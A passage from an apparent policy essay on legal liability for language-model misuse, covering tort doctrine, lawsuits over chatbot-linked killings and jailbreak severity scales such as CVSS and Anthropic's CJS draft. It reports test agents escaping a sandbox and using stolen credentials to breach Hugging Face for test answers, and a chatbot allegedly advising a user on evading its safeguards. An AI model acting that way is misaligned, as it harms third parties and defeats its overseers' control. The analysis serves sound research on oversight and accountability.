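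The burden of defence falls most heavily on those least able to adapt. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports a dispute between Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, and Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly. Hugging Face used an open GLM model to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, and Delangue says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos replies that an extortion gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital cannot. Both may well be right, since Hugging Face employs many people who understand AI and a hospital usually employs none.

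Downstream defence should have one advantage over the provider's safeguards, which is that some defenders are protecting themselves. A hospital that patches its computers has an owner's reason to spend money, which a provider lacks. But a company that makes DNA to order loses little if a customer starts an epidemic, at least until investigators trace the DNA to it, and a platform that is slow to remove a sexual image loses almost nothing. Such companies have the same incentive problem as the provider, the one Anderson described in 2001.

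The organisation that does the work doesn't have to be the one that pays for it. Anthropic covered a small part of the downstream work when it gave defenders early access to Mythos. Rescorla looks mainly to governments. He wants them to fund and coordinate repairs to the software in hospitals, power and water systems and to the free software that everyone relies on, because many of the people who maintain these have very little money. That would shift some of the cost from the victims to taxpayers, but the companies whose models made the repairs urgent would pay no more than anyone else.

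## The view that providers should answer in law for harm done by users

Most people who pay for defences against language model misuse cannot recover the cost from the company whose model made them necessary. A customer who dislikes a chatbot's safeguards can complain or cancel her subscription, but a pensioner who lost her savings to a fraudulent letter written with the chatbot never accepted its terms of use and had no say in how much the provider spent on stopping fraud. She couldn't have bargained with the provider, because neither knew that the other existed. Supporters of legal liability conclude that only the law can make the provider take her losses into account, by requiring it to pay for harm that reasonable safeguards would have prevented.

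Legal liability for harm done by users is compatible with the view that providers should count only their own losses, because damages and fines are among those losses. Anyone who wants providers to count harm to the public in full probably needs such liability, because a company can calculate that harm correctly and still decline to pay for preventing it.

Courts have long let bystanders sue the makers of ordinary products. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), the California Supreme Court allowed a claim by people whose car was hit by an allegedly defective one. The judges reasoned that bystanders deserve, if anything, more protection than buyers, because only buyers can inspect a car and choose a different one.

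### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Much of the economic case for liability comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way is to place the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", whoever could have prevented the accident for the least money. If a factory could prevent a $100 injury by spending $10, and the injured neighbour could prevent it only by spending $50, the factory should pay for the injury, because it will then spend the $10 to prevent it.

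Calabresi's test places liability on whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply. That is the criminal, who can prevent his own crime at no cost. The law already makes him liable, but he is often abroad, unidentified or penniless, and somebody else then has to bear the loss. Who that should be depends on the harm. The test strongly supports making a provider pay for fabricated nudes, because it can refuse to generate them at little cost and the woman depicted could hardly have prevented them. The argument is weaker for fraud, because a bank may be able to stop a fraudulent payment more cheaply than a model can recognise a fraudulent letter.

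When nobody knows who could avoid the harm most cheaply, Calabresi favoured putting the loss on the party that can most easily pay someone else to prevent it. A provider could subsidise a bank's fraud checks or pay for repairs to free software, while the pensioner couldn't find out which provider to approach. This is a reason to put the loss on the provider rather than the pensioner, but it doesn't help a court choose between the provider and the bank.

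Reinier Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986) deals with people who can stop someone else's wrongdoing by refusing to cooperate, such as an accountant who won't sign false accounts. Kraakman thought that the law should make gatekeepers liable only under four conditions:

- Ordinary penalties don't deter the wrongdoers.
- The gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to stop them.
- It can stop them reliably, whatever alternatives the market offers them.
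- Legal rules can induce it to detect the wrongdoing at reasonable cost.

Chatbot fraud meets the first two conditions fairly well. It meets the third less well, because a fraudster blocked by one provider can download an open-weight model. A break-in that only the newest models can carry out may meet the third condition for several months. Whether misuse meets the fourth depends on how clearly it differs from honest work, so sexual images are more likely to meet it than dual-use code.

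### The Hand formula

Courts usually hold people liable for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. The best-known attempt to define reasonable care in numbers comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability of the barge breaking away, *P*, the gravity of the resulting injury, *L*, and the burden of adequate precautions, *B*. An owner who does not take those precautions is negligent if *B* < *PL*.

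For a precaution that lowers the risk without removing it, *PL* should be the expected harm that the precaution prevents. The hypothetical safeguard cost $2 million a year and halved a 2% chance of $500 million in harm, so it prevented an average of $5 million in harm a year. A provider that leaves it out is negligent because the safeguard costs less than the harm it prevents, even though it would save the provider only $105,000 under the weak liability assumed earlier. A provider would not be negligent for leaving out a safeguard that had the same effect but cost $7 million a year, even though the total expected harm is $10 million.

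The burden also includes the safeguard's cost to honest customers. If the filter prevented legitimate work worth $4 million a year, *B* would be $6 million and the provider could properly omit the filter.

A negligence rule gives a provider a stronger incentive than the formula might suggest. If investigators always trace the misuse and courts award full damages, a provider without the safeguard expects to pay $10 million a year in damages. A provider that spends $2 million on the safeguard has met its duty and pays no damages, even for the misuse that still occurs, so it saves the full $10 million. Under strict liability, where a company pays for the harm no matter how careful it was, the safeguard would save it only $5 million.

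This difference matters when investigators can trace few cases. Leaving reputation aside, the provider would buy the safeguard under a negligence rule if investigators traced at least 20% of cases, but under strict liability only if they traced at least 40%. At the 10% assumed earlier, the provider would not buy it under either rule. Liability therefore works much better when combined with a duty to keep logs.

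Under strict liability, a court doesn't have to decide which safeguards were reasonable, which the provider knows far more about than the judge. The provider also pays for harm that no reasonable safeguard would have stopped, so it has a reason to consider whether to release a model at all.

### Lawsuits by people whom users harmed

Many lawsuits over chatbots come from users or their families. In August 2025, for example, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. The people in the cases below neither used the product that allegedly contributed to their injuries nor were related to someone who did.

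Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case* (2025) reports on a lawsuit that the plaintiff's lawyers called the first against an AI company over harm to a third party. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her. According to Courthouse News, he told the chatbot that his mother and a friend of hers had tried to poison him through his car's vents, and it allegedly described this as part of an assassination plot.

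The Adams case differs from ordinary misuse because nobody claims that Soelberg set out to obtain a weapon from the model. The estate alleges that the product was defectively designed and made its user more dangerous. A refusal filter aimed at people with criminal plans might have done nothing to protect Adams.

In *Jane Doe*, a stalking case from April 2026, the user's intentions were more obviously hostile. Edelson PC (2026), a law firm that represents Doe, Adams's estate and some of the other plaintiffs, says that Doe's former partner used ChatGPT to fabricate psychological reports about her. OpenAI's safety system had allegedly flagged him for "mass casualty weapons" before a human reviewer restored his account. Doe also reported him to OpenAI, and she says the company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but did not follow it up (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Accused of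 Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*).

The largest group of cases concerns killings in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, but she opened another. The first seven lawsuits, which Edelson filed in a California federal court in April, allege that a specialised OpenAI team found a credible threat to real people and urged the company to tell the police, but that company leaders overruled the team. OpenAI acknowledges that it didn't alert the police, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised.

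Chiang (2026), in *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*, reported that students and school staff were joining the families in court. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, reported that the province then sued OpenAI too. Government plaintiffs could matter a lot for smaller harms. Law firms that work for a share of the winnings, as Edelson does, have a reason to take cases with large damages and are unlikely to sue over one pensioner's $800, but an attorney general could sue on behalf of ten thousand pensioners.

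These cases are still at an early stage. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge suits, partly because it thinks they belong in British Columbia. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the public release of most of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She did not decide whether OpenAI owed the victims anything.

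### What a stranger has to prove

A plaintiff first has to show that the provider owed her a duty of care. The common law generally doesn't require anyone to protect a stranger from somebody else's crime. OpenAI relies on this rule in a case over a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

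One exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which a patient told his therapist that he meant to kill a particular woman, and then killed her. The California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim of a dangerous patient. The comparison with a chatbot provider is weak, because the provider has no clinical training and many of its users write about violence in fiction or in anger. If a service with a billion users reported just one in 100,000 of them each week, the police would receive 10,000 reports a week. But if the allegations about Tumbler Ridge are true, trained staff had already picked out one user and judged the threat to be real, which makes the comparison much closer.

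For most misuse, a plaintiff has a stronger argument than *Tarasoff*. A provider whose model writes malware for a criminal has supplied something harmful, not just failed to rescue a stranger. The claims in Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) include negligent entrustment, the rule that applies to someone who lends a car to a driver he knows is drunk, even if the victim has no relationship with the lender. This rule works best when the provider knew about a particular user, so on its own it could reward providers for not monitoring their users. A court can reduce that incentive by also asking what a reasonably careful provider would have known.

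Causation is harder to prove. The plaintiff must usually show that the harm would not have happened without the provider's negligence. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, the plaintiffs may have to show that the police would have acted on a warning in June 2025 and so prevented a shooting eight months later. A provider can also argue that the user would have got the same help elsewhere, which is the problem of marginal risk again.

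Conversations with a chatbot leave an unusually full record of what it contributed. The Canadian Press cites reports by the magazine *Mother Jones* that ChatGPT gave Van Rootselaar advice on getting around its safeguards and improving an ammunition device she had made with a 3D printer. Evidence like this can show whether a model added anything to an existing plan.

A victim of fraud usually has no record of which model wrote the letter that deceived her. The women who sued in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) couldn't identify the maker of a drug that their mothers had taken years earlier. California's highest court let them recover damages from several makers in proportion to each company's market share. That solution would be difficult to apply to language models because their safeguards differ greatly, whereas the drug was essentially the same whoever made it. A person could also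 have written the letter without any model.

The provider can also argue that the criminal is responsible, since judges have often treated a deliberate crime as breaking the chain of causation between an earlier careless act and the harm. But under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), an influential summary of American law, the crime does not relieve the first person of liability if its likelihood is what made that person's conduct negligent. Providers need malware filters because some users will commit crimes with malware, so it would be odd if those crimes excused a provider for leaving the filter out.

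This reply helps with negligence claims but less with claims of aiding and abetting, which the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs also make. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected a claim that social media companies had aided a terrorist group's attack by hosting and recommending its posts, because aiding and abetting required conscious and culpable participation in the wrong. A model that answers a killer's questions contributes more than a website that hosts his posts, but the company that runs the model may still know nothing about him.

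### Product or speech

Strict product liability applies only to products, and the American constitution protects speech. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court ruled against two people who sued the publisher of a mushroom guide after relying on it and becoming gravely ill. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. It distinguished the guide from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. Working code that a model writes to break into a hospital's computers seems closer to those charts than to the guide, unlike the political opinions the model expresses.

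A closer precedent for harm to third parties is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997). A man murdered three people after following a manual for contract killers, and their relatives sued its publisher. A federal appeals court let the case go ahead despite the constitutional protection of speech. However, the publisher had conceded, for the sake of argument, that it intended to help criminals. No chatbot provider would concede this, so the case is weaker support for suits against providers than its facts suggest.

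In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a user's suicide, a Florida federal judge declined at an early stage to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech and let product liability claims proceed. The parties later settled, so no higher court ruled on the question. It has come up again in a suit over the Florida State shooting. The plaintiff says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband, and she argues that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Her argument is probably strongest when applied to the company's choices about monitoring and design, which are conduct even if each answer is speech.

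A defrauded pensioner who won on all these points could still lose her case, because American courts are reluctant to award damages in negligence or product liability to someone who lost only money and suffered no injury or property damage. Her fraud may be the hardest of the harms in the earlier examples to remedy through private lawsuits.

### Harms larger than the provider's assets

A company can't pay more in damages than it has. Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) shows that someone who could cause more harm than he could pay for has too little reason to be careful or to buy insurance, since the insurance would mostly cover losses he would not otherwise have to pay.

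Suppose that investigators trace all misuse in the example with the $2 million safeguard, but the provider is a start-up with $50 million. Without the safeguard, it expects to lose 2% of $50 million, or $1 million, a year. This is less than the safeguard costs, so the company leaves it out. Under a negligence rule, the company would need at least $100 million for the safeguard to make financial sense. Under strict liability it would need $200 million, because it would still have to pay for harm that the safeguard failed to prevent.

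The largest providers could pay damages for frauds and shootings, but not for a pandemic. If each life is valued at $10 million, a pandemic that killed ten million people would do $100 trillion of harm. No company could pay that much, so the threat of damages can't make one take the full loss into account.

Lawmakers could require providers to carry insurance or hold a minimum amount of money. Insurers would then have their own reasons to inspect the safeguards, though they couldn't cover $100 trillion either. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from AI* (Weil, 2024) proposes punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have become catastrophes. Providers would then pay for the risk of a catastrophe in advance, since they could never cover the damages afterwards. The proposal is ingenious, but a jury would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen,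 and the first serious biological attack might come without any smaller case before it. Rules that apply before release seem better suited to harms on that scale.

### The case against liability

The most serious objection is that providers would block too much. A provider gets only a small part of the benefit from a helpful answer, but under full liability it would pay for all the harm from a dangerous one. Suppose each answer to a type of coding question is worth $8 to the customer and earns the provider 10 cents, and one in 10,000 leads to $50,000 of harm, or $5 per answer on average. Society gains an average of $3 from each answer, but a provider under strict liability would lose $4.90, so it would refuse to answer these questions.

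In 2018 Congress made websites liable for knowingly facilitating sex trafficking, and Craigslist, a classified advertising site, closed its whole American personals section to avoid risking its other services. Most people who used that section were presumably not traffickers.

A negligence rule gives providers less reason to refuse legitimate requests, because a provider that has taken every worthwhile precaution can answer a coding question without being liable for the occasional crime. But juries see the one request that led to a killing, and not the thousands of similar requests from novelists and security consultants, so a cautious company will still refuse more than the Hand formula requires. Lawmakers could protect companies that follow an approved standard, but someone would have to keep updating it as attackers change their methods.

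Liability could also discourage developers from releasing open-weight models. After release, a developer can't monitor users, close accounts or recall the model, and might face claims for years over versions that other people have altered. Small developers and universities would be least able to afford lawyers. The leading open models are Chinese, and victims would find it harder to sue a Chinese company than an American one, so liability might mostly move users to models whose developers are harder to sue.

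Supporters can reply that publishing a model irrevocably is a choice, and that careful developers can reduce the risk beforehand, for example by removing dangerous material from the training data. Courts could judge the developer by what it knew at release. This seems fair for a new and dangerous capability, but holding a developer liable would do little good if its model writes letters no better than a dozen others already online.

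Finally, critics fear that suing the provider shifts blame away from the criminal. It need not do so legally, because a court can hold the provider liable for carelessness while the criminal remains guilty of the crime. The objection is stronger when it concerns everyone else who could have prevented the harm. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, quotes OpenAI's argument that the case involves "local law enforcement, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation, and schools". A company has an obvious interest in pointing to these other factors, but Calabresi's test would require a court to consider them too.

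Dividing responsibility also weakens the provider's incentive to prevent harm. If a jury assigned 90% of the blame to a dead gunman with no money, and the law made each party pay only its own share, the provider would pay for a tenth of the harm.

### Agents that nobody directed

California's lawsuit against OpenAI involves no malicious user. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of its research environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. According to OpenAI's account, reported by KQED, the agents used a previously unknown flaw to reach a machine with internet access, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test, and broke in using stolen credentials and other means.

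California sued OpenAI on 16 November, ABC News reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). In *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, the California Attorney General calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out safeguards when it tests experimental models, ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped, and learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. The state is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and wants civil penalties and a court order to end the danger.

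Most of the difficulties a third party usually faces in holding a provider liable are absent in this case. There was no criminal intermediary between OpenAI and the victim, and breaking into a computer is very unlikely to count as protected speech. Investigators know the agents were OpenAI's. Hugging Face also lost control of its own systems and noticed, which makes this a recognisable security breach. The main dispute is likely to be about how much care OpenAI should have taken and whether it could have foreseen the attack.

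The Hand formula also gives a clearer result here, because the burden of isolating a test better falls mainly on the company that runs it, whereas a stricter filter on a public chatbot annoys honest customers. OpenAI was the only party that could have isolated the test, which makes it the cheapest cost avoider. It also can't simply blame the agents, because AB 316, a California law that took effect in January 2026, prevents companies that develop or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still contest causation and foreseeability.

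A win for California would not be a precedent for the pensioner, because a court could hold OpenAI fully responsible for its own agents and still find that the company owes nothing to people its customers defraud.

### Statutes and bills

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. Under the act, an incident is catastrophic if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The act covers expert-level help with a weapon and certain crimes a model commits without meaningful human oversight.

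When assessing a model's help, the act disregards information that anyone could get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose model of the kind behind chatbots). A developer therefore can't excuse its model by showing that a rival's model provides the same information. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That is less than the $2 million cost of the safeguard in the example, and none of it goes to victims.

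New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's. It requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, and its penalties rise to $3 million for repeated violations. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 attributed harm done by an intervening criminal to the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the criminal's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence, and the developer could reasonably have prevented it. That test was sensible, and a court could apply it to much smaller harms. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's.

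The European Union has gone further for one group of victims by banning AI "nudification" apps, which make sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Companies that break the AI Act's prohibitions risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Victims don't have to prove they lost money or find a lawyer before the authorities can act, though the fines don't compensate them.

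The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024) provides compensation for harm caused by defective products, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products sold after 9 December 2026. An injured person can claim without having bought or used the product, and the maker's liability is not reduced because a third party's act contributed to the damage. But the claimant must show that the product was defective, and can claim for injury and for damage to property or data, but not for stolen savings. The directive also exempts free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

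The United States has no comparable federal law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress: Rep. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A regulator with the power to stop a release can use it whether or not the developer could pay for a catastrophe afterwards.

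The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The liability rule would clearly help a future company in Hugging Face's position, but much less clearly someone whom a user deliberately harmed, because a model that writes a fraudster's letter does what its user intended.

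## How a jailbreak's severity is scored when the victim is a stranger

A regulator that can block a model, or a court deciding whether a provider took reasonable care, needs a way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. In June 2026 Anthropic and the American government disagreed about the seriousness of one. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, researchers at Amazon and several other companies reportedly jailbroke Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release and apparently obtained information useful for cyberattacks. Anthropic called the finding "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". The Commerce Department was worried enough to bar all foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic then withdrew it from the public. The two sides had no agreed scale to use, because the standard one for software flaws doesn't measure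 how serious a jailbreak is.

### How CVSS scores a flaw

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives a flaw in software or hardware a score from 0 to 10. A score of 9 or more is critical, 7 to 8.9 high, 4 to 6.9 medium, and 0.1 to 3.9 low. FIRST, an American non-profit that supports the teams that respond to computer attacks, owns the system and released version 4.0 in November 2023.

In FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), an analyst starts with the flaw's "base" properties, which stay the same over time and wherever people use the software. Some describe how easy the flaw is to exploit, such as whether the attacker can work over the internet or has to touch the device, and whether a victim has to click on something. The others describe the damage. The analyst rates the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability as high, low or none, first for the system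 that contains the flaw (the "vulnerable system") and then for any other system whose security the attack violates (a "subsequent system"). If an attacker uses a flaw to break out of a rented virtual machine and delete files on the computer that hosts it, the attack harms both systems.

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains that its volunteers sorted about 15 million possible combinations of ratings into 270 groups, had experts compare the groups in pairs, and ranked them with the method used to rank chess players. A score of 8 therefore means that experts consider a flaw worse than one that scores 6, but the scores don't measure dollars or injuries.

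Version 3 took later systems into account through a single setting called scope, which version 4 replaced with the separate ratings. Version 4 also added a way to record danger to people. Suppose a flaw in a hospital's infusion pump lets an attacker change the dose. If a major injury or worse is predictable, the hospital can enter "safety" as the impact, which ranks above "high" and can raise the score. The pump's manufacturer can also flag the danger, but this doesn't change the score. NIST, which runs the main American database of software flaws, publishes only base scores, so its scores leave safety out.

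CVSS can take the patient, a third party, into account only because an attack on the pump's integrity or availability endangers him. Even then, FIRST lists "life or property threatened" and monetary losses among the factors that fall outside CVSS and that each organisation has to weigh for itself.

### Scoring a jailbreak with CVSS

A jailbreak that gets a chatbot to write malware works over the internet and needs no help from a victim, so it would rate as easy to exploit. But, as with the fraudulent letter, the provider's system suffers no damage, so the analyst has to enter "none" for all three kinds of damage to the vulnerable system. If the ratings for subsequent systems are also "none", the score is 0.0. Strictly speaking, the jailbreak isn't a vulnerability, because FIRST defines one as a weakness that an attacker can exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of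 some system.

The user guide tells analysts to stop at the outcome they are confident an attacker can achieve, which discourages them from counting the computers that the malware later infects as subsequent systems. In one of its examples, a flaw reveals an administrator's password, and the analyst counts only the password's disclosure because the attacker may have nowhere to log in. Similarly, someone who has just obtained malware still has to get it onto a hospital's computers. The analyst could be more confident if the user had jailbroken an agent and the agent itself broke into the hospital, and CVSS could then produce a high score. Counting affected computers would still leave out the harm to the defrauded pensioner and the woman in a fabricated sexual image, because neither harm requires damage to the victim's computer.

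Treating the jailbreak as an attack on the model's integrity would stretch FIRST's definition of integrity, which concerns changes to data. It would raise the score above zero, but the score would be the same whether the model wrote ransomware or a rude poem.

*On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) applied CVSS and three other rating methods to 56 attacks on language models, including jailbreaks, prompt injection and model copying, and found that scores barely varied between types of attack. Language models produced the assessments, which may have evened out the scores, but one would also expect little variation from methods that focus on damage to the attacked system.

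FIRST lets industries add new groups of metrics to CVSS, and these can change the score, so someone could write an extension for misuse. But the extension could not change the existing definitions, and it would apply to something that doesn't count as a flaw under CVSS.

### Anthropic's draft scale

In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic said it had begun to develop a new scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, so that developers could sort incoming reports and describe the danger to governments in consistent terms. Developers will have many reports to sort. According to CNAS, UK AISI needed only six hours of testing to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a Resilient Cyber commentary for security professionals, argues that because nobody can fully solve the problem of jailbreaks, organisations need a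 standard measure of severity to decide what to deal with first.

The early draft that Anthropic then published is called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS, and covers only help with cyberattacks. Its levels are CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends them to be exponential, so that each level is several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

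- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has, such as scanners and public attack software. The top score of 4 is for expert-level output, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- Breadth is how many targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
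- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill an attacker who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public technique gets full marks. One that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential, can score 0.

Capability gain and ease of weaponization concern different skills. A jailbreak might give an expert hacker something new but require unusual skill with language models, or it might be trivial to use but help only beginners. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain because the attacker needs an expert to pick out the parts that work.

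If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, even if it is public and works on everything. Otherwise the assessor adds up the four scores to get a provisional level, which the assessor can raise but not lower. Reasons to raise it include a single output that is dangerous on its own (such as a new critical flaw in widely used software), a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a combination with other known jailbreaks that makes the risk much worse.

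Adding the scores makes sense if each axis is also roughly exponential. If one jailbreak works on ten times as many targets as another and makes each attack twice as likely to succeed, it could do about twenty times the harm. On a logarithmic scale, that multiplication becomes addition, because log(10 × 2) = log 10 + log 2. The rule about zero gain also fits this reading, since multiplying any number of targets by zero gain gives zero.

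CJS starts from what an attacker gains, so it can give a high score to a jailbreak that leaves the model intact, and in that respect it covers third parties much better than CVSS. But no axis measures how many people the attacks would hurt or how badly, although the top score for capability gain mentions severe consequences. An assessor could give the same level to equally useful techniques for breaking into hospitals and into online games, unless she used her discretion to raise the score for hospitals. The filters that the scale accompanies don't cover fraud without malware, so CJS doesn't score the harm to the pensioner either.

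### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in very widely used software that was disclosed in December 2021. In its example, someone jailbreaks a model into finding the flaw. Two versions are set in December 2021 and assume that no other tool or model could have found it, so the jailbreak counts as more severe. The third is set today, when the flaw is famous and every scanner detects it, so the capability gain and the CJS level are both zero, even though the model does the same thing in all three versions.

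This seems right for deciding what to fix first. A company that still hasn't patched Log4Shell could lose just as much to an attacker today as in 2021, but the attacker doesn't need a jailbroken model to find the flaw. A provider that rushed to block the jailbreak would inconvenience its customers without protecting that company.

The baseline also includes other AI models. Anthropic tries to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find. If many models can find one, Anthropic would rather let Fable 5 find it too, so that defenders can repair it. This policy is sensible for a dual-use capability, but it means that the capability gain from a jailbreak can fall to zero because rival models have become just as dangerous, not only because an ordinary scanner can find the same vulnerabilities. Google's bounty rules, which exclude harms already possible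 with other tools, allow the same result.

### Reports, rivals and a possible successor

Along with the draft, Anthropic opened a programme for reporting potential cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 on HackerOne, a website through which companies receive reports of security flaws. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* describes this programme as open and friendly to disclosure but unpaid, and Anthropic's programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks as "locked-down". The article attributes the difference to outside pressure, since Anthropic had just lost its new model to government action over a cyber jailbreak. A more innocent explanation is that publishing a cyber jailbreak can help defenders find and repair flaws, while it is harder to think of a similar benefit from publishing one about biological weapons.

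CNAS had proposed a different set of axes in June. Universality resembles Anthropic's breadth but covers every kind of dangerous request, so one scale could include weapons as well as hacking. Depth is whether a jailbreak works for a single question, a whole conversation, or an agent's long task. It is a useful addition, because an agent that stays jailbroken for hours can do much more than a chatbot that answers one forbidden question. UK AISI jailbroke Fable 5 for single questions within hours and for longer agent tasks within days. "Unlocks" is how dangerous the resulting content is, given whether people could already get it elsewhere. Diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique.

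The biggest difference is who does the scoring. CNAS wants two American agencies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, to receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak and its variants, and test it on models across the industry.

In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed its own CVSS-style rating system. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria resemble Anthropic's first three axes, so the proposal may well have grown out of the draft. If the large developers adopt it, a government could at least compare their reports, which it couldn't do in June.

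### CVSS and CJS compared

| | CVSS 4.0 | Anthropic's CJS draft |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | How easy a flaw is to exploit and how much it damages computer systems | How much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities and how soon he could use it |
| Whose loss counts | Owners of the vulnerable system and of later systems; people at risk of serious injury, if the system's user adds them | Potential victims of cyberattacks, indirectly; the provider's own loss plays no part |
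| Change over time | The base score is fixed; evidence about attacks can change the full score | The level falls as other tools improve and rises as the technique spreads |
| Who can check it | Anyone who understands the flaw and has the published ratings | People who know the technique, can use the model and know what other tools could do at the time |

FIRST tells analysts to assume that the attacker knows everything about the flaw, so the base score doesn't depend on how widely the flaw is known. Anthropic's discoverability score does depend on this, and a jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores 0 on that axis. That score is reasonable only if nobody hostile has found the jailbreak independently, and a foreign intelligence agency that had found it would not tell anyone.

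CVSS scores are also easier to check than CJS scores. The company that maintains the flawed software often assigns the CVSS score and has an interest in a low one, but FIRST requires whoever publishes a score to publish the ratings behind it, so another analyst can dispute a single rating. With CJS, the provider can't share the evidence freely, because publishing the technique would itself raise the discoverability score. The rule that nobody may lower the computed level offers some protection against wishful thinking, but a provider could still give low marks on the axes. In the dispute over Fable 5, the words "narrow" and "non-universal" described only the jailbreak's breadth, not its capability gain. An outside agency that reproduced the jailbreak, as CNAS suggests, could have scored both.

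A CVSS score doesn't depend on whether the attacker had another way in. If a house has two unlocked windows, an inspector who works like CVSS reports both. An inspector who works like CJS could report neither, because locking either one would leave the burglar the other. A homeowner would see the mistake and lock both windows, but with language models each window belongs to a different company, so no one company can lock both.

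### Three equal models

Suppose an attacker succeeds 1% of the time without a language model and 3% of the time with any one of three equally good models. Using more than one doesn't help further. Out of 1,000 attempts a year, 10 would succeed without the models and 30 with them. If each successful attack costs its victims $1 million, the models together add $20 million of harm a year.

If one model is removed, its users switch to the other two and still succeed 3% of the time, so the model's marginal risk is zero. The same is true of the other two models, so each provider can correctly report that its model adds no risk, even though together the three models have tripled the number of successful attacks.

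Other baselines give different answers, here in percentage points of added risk:

| Baseline | First model released | Second | Third | Total |
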